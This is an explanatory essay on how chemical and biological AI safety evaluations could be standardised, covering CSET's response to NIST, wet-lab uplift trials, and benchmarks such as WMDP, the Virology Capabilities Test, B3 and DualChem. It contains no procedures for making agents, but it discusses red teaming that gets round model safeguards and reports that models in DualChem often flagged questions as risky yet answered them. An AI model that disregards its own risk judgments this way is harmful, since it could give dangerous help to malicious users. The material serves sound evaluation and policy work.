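# Standards for Chemical and Biological AI Safety Evaluations: Caveats, Flexibility and Fit to the Model Tested

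## What is being tested, and who would set the standard?

A chemical or biological safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm with a chemical or biological agent. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government bodies run them too, but they share no settled standard for which tests to use, how to run them or how to interpret the results. In the United States, the obvious body to write one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards. In October 2024, NIST asked for public comments on the subject through a request for information (RFI). Batalis and Venkatram (2024) replied in *RFI Response* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. They advised that any standard should come with caveats, leave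 evaluators room to adapt it, and specify which models it is for.

What that advice amounts to depends on the systems under test and on what kind of document a "standard" turns out to be.

### The systems

Three kinds of AI system come up in this debate. A harmless protein, the enzyme in washing powder that breaks down stains, is enough to show how they differ.

A general-purpose model is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that answers questions and carries out tasks in many fields, including chemistry and biology. A student could ask one why an enzyme stops working in very hot water and get a few paragraphs of explanation. A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. A chemist could give it the enzyme's sequence (the order of its amino acids) and get back sequences for altered versions that should hold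 their shape at a higher temperature. The output is often a string of letters or a three-dimensional structure, which takes some training to interpret. An autonomous experimental platform uses AI to plan experiments and run them on laboratory equipment. It could choose the temperatures at which to test the altered enzymes, move the liquids, measure how much activity remains and use the results to choose the next round of trials.

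Tests have to differ by type of model because each type raises a different worry. Batalis and Venkatram write that the most often cited risk with chatbots is that a non-expert could get comprehensive instructions for a weapon. With design tools, it is that a malicious user could design a new or more dangerous pathogen or toxin. With automated platforms, it is that such a user could hand over the planning and the physical work to the platform.

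The washing-powder example also shows why this field is hard to police. The same physics keeps a research protein, a medicine and a toxin stable, so a model that can stabilise the first two can stabilise the third. Biologists call such knowledge "dual use". Batalis and Venkatram conclude that there is little point in asking whether a specialised model is dual-use or could produce a harmful output, because the answer is always yes.

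### The tests

CSET divides evaluations into those of the model alone ("is it capable?") and those of the model as used by a person ("is it useful?"). Evaluators have four main methods.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. Evaluators give the same benchmark to many models to compare their scores.

In red teaming, people or partly automated systems act as adversaries and try to get round a model's safeguards or make it behave in ways its developer did not intend. This mostly tests how well the safeguards work.

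An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model, and the improvement is the uplift. Evaluators may look at whether the model makes success quicker or easier, which would lower the barrier to misuse, or whether it helps people achieve a more dangerous result than they otherwise could, which would raise the ceiling on harm.

In an expert review without testing, specialists study a model's design, training data and intended use to judge whether it could plausibly contribute to harm. The review costs little and produces no dangerous output because the specialists do not run the model, but its result is an opinion rather than a measurement.

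Benchmarks belong to the first of CSET's two groups, while red teaming and uplift studies belong to the second. Readers can easily miss the difference when a developer publishes a single number. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions about enzymes correctly. That benchmark score doesn't show whether the chatbot would help an amateur make a working detergent. To find out, an evaluator might ask 100 amateurs to make one and give half of them the chatbot. If 20 of the 50 with the chatbot succeed and 15 of the 50 without it do, the success rates are 40% and 30%, and the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. A model can score very well on the benchmark and still provide almost no uplift, for instance because the amateurs could have found the same facts with a search engine.

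### What "standard" can mean

People use the word "standard" loosely, which causes a good deal of apparent disagreement. A benchmark is sometimes called a standard, and it is the most rigid kind because every model gets the same questions and the same marking. An evaluation protocol is a procedure for choosing, running and interpreting tests. It may include a benchmark, and it may leave some choices to the evaluator, such as which tools the model can use or how many attempts it gets. A reporting standard lists what evaluators have to disclose afterwards, such as the model version, the tools and the number of attempts. It doesn't specify the test, so two laboratories could meet the same reporting standard with entirely different tests.

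Voluntary guidance and legal requirements can have identical content but differ in force. If a NIST guideline recommended ten attempts at each task, a developer that allowed only one would break no law, but it could face a penalty if a regulation required ten. A legislature can later write a voluntary guideline into a statute, or a government customer can write it into a contract, making it binding on whoever the statute or contract covers.

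CSET's advice concerns voluntary standards, since it refers to standards that NIST "recommends". Batalis and Venkatram do not say whether they mean benchmarks, protocols or reporting rules. This omission matters most for their demand for flexibility, which fits a protocol far more easily than a benchmark, because a benchmark requires every evaluator to use the same questions.

### NIST and its AI centre

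NIST, part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, works on measurement science, standards and technology. It does not license AI models and cannot forbid a release. Its AI centre is tasked with helping industry develop "voluntary standards" and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to the centre's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," as reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST's later guidance on AI evaluation is also voluntary.

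The centre has changed its name, which makes the documents hard to follow. It began in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and issued the request for information under that name. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Writing the next day, Carvao (2025) read the announcement as a commitment to AI standards that shifted the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, but promised that commercial systems would stay secure to national security standards. A slide from NIST (2025) that June confirms that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST.

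The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre was still called CAISI on 21 July 2026, when Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as its head. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but it most likely fell in the two weeks after the order. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order currently defines "Super Intelligence"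 as the same technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition.

The centre has a new name, but its work has changed less. NIST still makes it responsible for guidelines and best practices for measuring the security of AI systems, in wording close to that of 2025 but with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and the risks it focuses on include biosecurity and chemical weapons.

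It is unclear whether the centre can write a demanding standard. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The centre's legal basis is also unsettled. In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill to establish it in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

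### The request of October 2024

NIST accepted comments from 4 October to 3 December 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (NIST, 2024) gives the purpose as developing well-informed ways to assess and mitigate the risks of "chem-bio AI models" while enabling responsible innovation. The full notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (NIST, 2024), defines these as models that can help people analyse, predict or generate "novel chemical or biological sequences, structures, or functions".

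That definition is wide. NIST's examples include protein design tools, genome assembly tools, experimental simulation tools, autonomous experimental platforms, and foundation models (large models that can serve as a base for many uses) trained on chemical or biological data. NIST does not name ordinary chatbots, although a capable one can clearly help analyze a biological sequence. Batalis and Venkatram describe GPQA and WMDP, two benchmarks that cover chemistry and biology, as intended for chatbots "rather than chem-bio AI models", but a few pages later they discuss chatbots as one type of chem-bio model. A standard that left the term this loose would leave evaluators unsure whether it applied to chatbots, the most widely used of these systems.

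The notice has five groups of questions, covering how to assess dangerous capabilities, how to reduce misuse, models that work in combination, the effect on existing biosecurity measures, and future research and cooperation. Question 1d bears most directly on standards. In it, NIST asked how far evaluation methods can be "generalizable" across different types of chem-bio model, and how far evaluators have to tailor them to specific types. If general methods work, NIST could write one protocol, and results for a chatbot and a protein design tool might be comparable. Otherwise, it would need several protocols, or one that fixes a few steps and leaves the rest open.

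CSET is closer to favoring evaluations tailored to each type of model. Batalis and Venkatram write that benchmarking and red teaming are relevant to every type of chem-bio model, but that evaluators have developed them mostly for chatbots, and that applying them to design tools and automated platforms will take further work.

### CSET's three demands

Batalis and Venkatram ask three things of any chem-bio evaluation standard that NIST endorses. It should be "appropriately caveated", evaluators should be able to adapt it to their own purpose, and it should make clear which models it is meant for. This recommendation closes a passage on studies of how people use models, where they argue that human differences are hard to standardise and that results depend heavily on interpretation. However, its wording covers all chem-bio safety evaluations.

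An "appropriately caveated" standard has to limit what people conclude from a result. Batalis and Venkatram treat interpretation as the last of three steps in designing any evaluation, after deciding what to measure and how to measure it, and they think that what a result does not show matters more than what it does. Under such a standard, the score of the chatbot with 95 correct answers about enzymes would come with a statement that the test involved no laboratory work and no human users. CSET does not provide model wording for this statement or say whether the caveats belong in the standard, in each evaluator's report, or in both.

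The flexibility Batalis and Venkatram call for applies to the test procedure. Evaluators could change parts of a test to suit their purpose, and elsewhere in the response Batalis and Venkatram say it should fit the type of model and the specific risk. For example, an uplift study might recruit participants with no laboratory training if the concern is novices, or biologists, with a harder task, if the concern is experts. Batalis and Venkatram don't limit how much an evaluator can change or say who would check the changes.

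Batalis and Venkatram also want standards to be "specific in their intended target models", so each standard would have to state which models it is for. An evaluation's target model is the model or type of model that it is designed for and that its result applies to. If a standard stated that a set of written questions was meant for chatbots, an evaluator who wanted to assess a protein design tool would know to use a different test. Batalis and Venkatram write about types of model throughout, and they leave open whether a standard should also tie a result to one named version.

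## What can a test result show about risk, and which caveats does it need?

A developer that gives its model a biology test wants to know whether releasing the model would make an attack more likely. A score alone doesn't show this. An evaluator has to infer from the model's correct answers that it has a wider ability, then that this ability would help a real person do a real task, and then that the help would raise that person's chance of causing harm.

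Each inference from a test result to a claim about risk needs its own evidence. An evaluator can show that right answers come from a wider ability by testing the same ability with new questions in a different form. Showing that the ability helps people requires an uplift study. Whether that help leads to harm depends on who would attempt an attack, what else they would need and who might stop them, which cannot be learned by testing a model. Even when a model is "useful" in Batalis and Venkatram's sense, someone who can write a plan for misuse may be unable to carry it out.

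### From right answers to a real ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users claim it measures. Batalis and Venkatram compare a lack of it to a student acing an exam without understanding the subject. In biology, a written question about a failed experiment usually includes the relevant facts and leaves out the irrelevant ones, while a scientist at the bench may have a blurred image and two measurements that disagree. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) argues that existing benchmarks may miss this ambiguity because they are built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers. The company's new benchmark has 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. If a model did well on the polished figures and badly on the raw data, evaluators would know that the older tests had measured something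 narrower than laboratory judgement.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often read biology benchmark scores as a forecast of how useful a model will be to novices, even though experts write many of the questions in technical language. A novice would first have to come up with the question, and describing a problem precisely is already part of solving it, so the scores include work that the expert did rather than the model.

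### From an ability to help for a real person

People using a model can score well below the model alone, and one widely used benchmark gives a rough idea of the gap. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with help from language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% with no human involved. These figures come from different studies, and the latest models may be newer than the ones the novices used, so the gap between novices and models is only approximate. Still, a novice who copied out a model's answers should have scored about as well as the model. The test is also a written one, so it doesn't measure hands-on laboratory skill.

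Hong and colleagues studied the question in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological materials. They ran a randomised controlled trial, assigning access to AI models by chance so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

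The participants had five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They received goals and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant. They got no protocols, and no teaching beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals shouldn't explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

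Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results, however, mildly favor the model group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the team split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

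### Why four successes against five settle so little

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change the result when each group has about 76 people and only about 6% succeed. If two more people in the model group had finished the core tasks, six of 77 would have succeeded, and the model group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%.

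Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio, the model group's success rate divided by the internet group's, of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true ratios that would fit the data reasonably well. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with a true success rate for model users anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. The chatbots could therefore reduce successes by about three-quarters or multiply them by more than two and a half.

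The trial was designed to be much more precise. The team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, in which case about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference (the trial's statistical power). Far fewer people finished, so the power was much lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, here 5 to 71, so doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If language models helped novices that much, a trial of this size would miss the effect nearly two times in three.

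The trial was still informative because it tested earlier forecasts. In a companion study, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of novices to succeed without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. The forecast of a large absolute gain was badly off. But the forecasts also implied that models would multiply a novice's chances by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the trial's interval. The forecasters may mainly have underestimated how hard the work is, with or without a model.

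The team later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave it more successes to count because more people succeed at a single task than at the whole sequence. It estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the true figure is above 1. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Some help is therefore more likely than none, and a tripling is unlikely. The team chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. The "1.4 times" estimate needs its interval when cited, as does a finding of "no difference".

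### What went wrong for the participants

A null result is more informative when we know its cause. One explanation is that people lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from laboratory work and is hard to get from text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. These explanations have very different consequences for policy, because a new model can fix bad advice more easily than it can make up for a lack of practical skill.

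*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The analysis focused on one of the core tasks, where participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. In the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most people had the right plan but failed at the practical work.

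But the notebooks show that many participants had requested several materials at once, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. This leaves 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had used an approach that could have worked.

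That 41% may overstate the hands-on success rate. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The basic finding still seems sound to me, and it fits what the trial team saw. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in the Hindustan Times feature that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

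Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They suggest that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That's reasonable, but better advice is again evidence only about the model, and testing the prediction would take another laboratory trial with novices. The analysis does establish that the 2025 result will become outdated quickly. To the extent that the models' errors caused that result, it applies less to each new model.

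### Studies published since

No one appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. The newer studies mostly test people's written plans, which is cheaper and safer but doesn't show whether they could do the laboratory work.

The AI developer Reflection describes a small study in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten novices used a pre-launch version of its model Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another company's model, to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat. Reviewers marked the plans against 14 indicators. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

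These zeros could easily reassure people more than they should. The median of ten scores is zero whenever at least six of them are zero, so four of the ten Beam users could have written flawless plans without changing it. In biosecurity, those four are the people to worry about. Reflection tested whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3 does, which bears on the extra risk of releasing Beam. The comparison can't show whether either model helps more than a search engine, because no group worked without a model.

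In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that studies are hard to compare because they define a non-expert, a threat, a baseline and a meaningful effect differently. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They say evaluators should settle all four definitions before they start. The team, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, evaluated a model before its release. Their participants had limited education in the relevant science. Some planned with the model from the beginning, some used only public tools, and others planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on the next. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

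Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert-level instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size over public tools, only in the radiological domain. The quality of instructions reflects a model's capability, not how much it adds to public tools, so an evaluator who looked only at quality would have warned of risk in more domains than the comparison between groups could support. The chemical and biological findings are null results about written plans, and they don't show what would happen in a laboratory.

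RAND's 2024 red-team study is out of date because it tested models from the summer of 2023, though many people still cite it as evidence that chatbots don't help with biological attacks. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Batalis and Venkatram drew a different conclusion from the study, which has held up better, that variation in the participants' expertise probably accounted for more of the difference between plans than access to a model did.

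The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing these studies' estimates directly, because the studies range from written benchmarks to controlled laboratory tasks. The same caution applies to lining them up by date to look for a trend. The review also explains why the effect of AI assistance depends on who uses it. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack enough practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information may help them more. Insiders can get round checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists and advanced facilities. A trial of undergraduates working alone covers only part of the lone-actor case.

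### Reading too much into a score, or into its absence

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A co-author of the wet-lab trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recalls that it was unclear how much models with such scores would help novices. The trial's four successes out of 77 were far fewer than one would expect if the 94% result meant that amateurs could now do expert laboratory work.

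The opposite mistake is to take those four successes as proof that models are safe. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A trial measures what a model can do together with how well its participants use it, and these participants varied greatly in how they used it. Some hardly used the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment may help a model to diagnose what went wrong. The METR post adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so telling people to use the chatbot more might not have changed much. Better results may require better prompting. Prompting is part of elicitation, the evaluators' term for the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time they use to bring out a model's best performance.

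A low benchmark score used to be more informative than a high one. When models did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk, because they could reasonably assume that a model with poor answers had little to offer. The METR post points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer count on low scores to establish safety. Since high scores don't establish danger, risk assessments now depend heavily on human trials that are small, slow and hard to interpret.

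### The sceptics and the case for precaution

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, think the discussion has drifted from the evidence. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia continues to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. They compare this to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when speculation by people from adjacent or unrelated fields drowned out those who knew about unconventional weapons, and US leaders paid little attention as several states went on developing and using them. Meanwhile the government has been cutting the staff, reports and forums that could correct the speculation. On this view, officials who spend time on hypothetical attackers with chatbots have less time for weapons programmes that already exist.

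This bears on the final inference, from help to harm, which the evaluation literature covers least. The studies above all concern what a person could do with a model, and none shows that anyone is trying, or that such a person could get the materials and escape notice. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in the Hindustan Times feature, says that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A test built around an attacker for whom there is no evidence can produce precise numbers about a non-existent risk. But past attacks are an imperfect guide to what people will attempt with tools earlier attackers lacked, and the sceptics' argument gets weaker as those tools improve.

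People who favour precaution argue that inexperience may offer little protection against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, with other SecureBio scientists who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on a lack of skills to prevent it. The wet-lab trial partly supports them. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it. However, hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence, which counts against their argument.

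The METR post's better argument is that large trials take too long. It reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. If they wait for a trial to prove danger before they build safeguards, the dangerous model will already be in use. The post recommends building safeguards first and running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests. That schedule only works for releases a company can at least partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

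I find the argument about time hard to answer, because it holds even if the sceptics are right about today's models. But it has a limit, because no trial of a feasible size can rule out every small effect. "We can't rule it out" will always be true of every model. A rule that required proof of safety would therefore forbid every model, but waiting for proof of danger would mean acting too late. Evaluators can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter and what they would do if they found one that large, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

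### Caveats that would do some work

A useful caveat prevents a specific mistake. A general warning that "results should be interpreted with care" would technically meet CSET's demand for caveats but wouldn't change anyone's mind. It is true, for example, that the Beam study's result is "not statistically significant", but readers also need to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

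The table below lists the caveats that a standard could require, using the wet-lab trial as an example. The threat model is the stated account of who might cause harm, by what route, and which steps AI could make easier. The entry on detectable effects matters mainly for null results, while the entry on untested steps matters for any result.

| Caveat | What it would state for the 2025 trial | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
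|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice working alone to acquire laboratory skills | "The models don't help anyone", including teams, insiders and states |
| User's skill | No more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques | Trained biologists would gain as little as novices did |
| Comparison group | People with the internet but no AI tools | The result shows what a new model adds for people who already have an older one |
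| Elicitation | Four hours of training, no safety classifiers, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image | This is the most that anyone could get out of these models |
| Untested steps | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the separate tasks into one project | Someone who completes the tasks could carry out an attack |
| Detectable effect | About a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success | No significant difference means no difference |
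| Date | Models available between June and August 2025 | The result still holds for models released in 2026 |

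## What do fixed benchmarks offer, and where do they fail?

No developer could run a trial like the wet-lab one for every release. A benchmark is far cheaper because the evaluator only has to give a model written questions and mark the answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) concludes that uplift studies, which also face ethical constraints, can't replace tests of the model alone.

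### What a standards body gains

Fixed benchmarks cost little and make models easier to compare. Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 60% of a set of biology questions, and six months later that a new model correctly answered 70% of a new set. The new model may know more, or the new questions may be easier. Giving both models the same questions removes the second explanation. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) start from this need for comparison in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, writing that developers have to know how their models' capabilities for misuse change over time against "a consistent standard".

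A fixed test is also repeatable. A second laboratory that puts the same questions to the same model under the same conditions should get nearly the same score, whereas the result of a red-team exercise depends heavily on who took part.

Finally, a fixed benchmark gives a developer less room to choose questions that produce the score it wants. Developers usually want high scores, but they may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous knowledge. A developer that wrote its own questions could pick topics on which its model is weak. A shared benchmark prevents this, though the developer can still choose which benchmark results to publish. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, puts defining the objective and selecting the benchmark together in its first stage, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

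*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on chemical threats, argues that a one-off paper becomes a standard when it produces a versioned, citable benchmark that others must report against. This describes fairly well how benchmarks spread, and it also explains why a weak benchmark can last, since each new developer reports a score on the same benchmark as the previous one.

### What the main tests ask

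Marshall and colleagues sort biological tests of language models by what they measure. Some test what a model knows, others whether it can do useful research tasks, and others whether it refuses requests it should refuse.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions that software can mark in seconds. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge that the test's designers did not want to publish. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has long left models little room to improve. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 82.2%, according to a draft framework from xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models. *SciHazard* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that tests of this type measure factual recall instead of realistic misuse and cover too few fields.

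The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work. Dozens of virologists supplied its troubleshooting questions, many of which combine text with images. Its multiple-response format, in which more than one listed statement can be correct, makes guessing much harder. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time on a question with four options and one right answer, but would succeed only once in 32 attempts if a model had to judge five statements correctly. A score of 35% on this test can therefore reflect more knowledge than 50% on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

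The best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%, according to the same xAI draft. More recent models score 55% to 61%, far above the experts' 22% but well short of a perfect score.

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) forgoes automatic marking in order to test something closer to misuse. Ackerman and colleagues wrote 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats, including steps that involve no biology. They kept only prompts that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools, so a good answer suggests that the model offers more than an internet search would. The prompts have no published answer key. In the 2025 pilot, 15 specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated one unnamed open-source model's answers for accuracy, completeness, danger to the public if released, novelty, and the likelihood that a user would accept them.

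Ackerman and colleagues then counted the answers that reached a cautious threshold of 6 out of 10 and a more tolerant one of 8. At the cautious threshold, 87.7% of answers were accurate enough, but only 42.3% were complete enough and 17.8% dangerous enough. One answer in ten met all three conditions at that threshold, and one in a hundred did at the tolerant one.

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk, and gave it a B+ on the cautious standard and an A- on the tolerant one. The grades look generous, because experts considered 10% of the 942 answers, or about 94, to be accurate, fairly complete and potentially hazardous. The model also refused only about 8% of the prompts, although the team would expect a safe model to refuse most of them. The team deliberately tried to keep refusals low in this test, so ordinary users might see more.

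B3's published results are also inconsistent on one measure, which counts answers that are either dangerous or both accurate and complete. At the cautious threshold, the overall figure is 47.6%, but the paper's breakdown gives at least 75.9% in each of nine categories. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so either the two results were scored by different rules or one of them is wrong. A fixed set of questions gives comparable results only if the scoring rule is fixed too.

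B3 is also slower to mark than WMDP. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, and testing one model took 3,000 to 6,000 assessments. Ackerman and colleagues say the process still needs far fewer resources than red teaming.

### DualChem

The newest of these tests is DualChem, a benchmark for "dual-use" chemistry published on 28 October 2026 by Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments. It is the first benchmark to come out of a research agreement that Scale and NIST's AI centre announced in February 2025. Scale wrote it with advice from the centre and other government experts on its scope and categories. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

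DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, from designing molecules to purifying and checking the product. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them before inclusion. Earlier safety tests often used plainly harmful requests, whereas a DualChem question might come from a graduate student with good reasons for asking or from someone with bad ones.

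The more than 30 models tested in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose accuracy rose from about 32% without a language model to about 48% with one. But the assisted chemists did only about as well as the average model alone, and much worse than the best models. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't judge how precise the uplift of about 16 percentage points is.

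Other written tests show a similar pattern. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with models did better and beat experts on some tasks, but the models often scored even higher on their own. As the wet-lab trial suggests, gains on written tests may not carry over to lab work, so DualChem's 16 points don't predict what chemists could make.

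Sehwag found that models often identified a question as potentially harmful but gave a substantive answer anyway. Across the models, identifying a risk was only weakly connected with refusing to answer. She told FedScoop that she would expect a model to refuse more often when it rated the risk high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency". The models' ratings of each case's severity also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

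These questions were chosen because they have legitimate uses, and a model that refused every one would fail the graduate student, so answering them isn't in itself a fault. The evidence of a fault is that the models' estimates of risk had little effect on what they did. If a model behaves this way, training it to recognise risk more accurately won't make it safer by itself.

To judge whether a particular refusal is right or wrong, someone must decide in advance which questions a model should answer. Marshall and colleagues do this in BioTIER, for which their experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse from general users and 144 that it should always answer. A model that refuses everything does perfectly on the first group and fails the second completely. DualChem can show that models are inconsistent, while BioTIER can show whether they refuse too much or too little, provided the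 evaluator accepts its experts' judgment of which prompts a model should refuse.

### How precise is 67%?

A developer's model might score 63% on DualChem, where the top score is 67%. Whether it is really less capable than the top-scoring model depends on what the score is supposed to describe.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark is meant to represent. Evaluators commonly confuse such measures or fail to state their uncertainty properly, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

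The safety concern is dual-use chemistry in general, and another 600 questions from the same experts would have given a somewhat different score. There is no sampling error from the choice of questions if the developer only wants to know how the model did on these 600, in which case 67% means 402 right answers. Even then, the score may vary a little between runs, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

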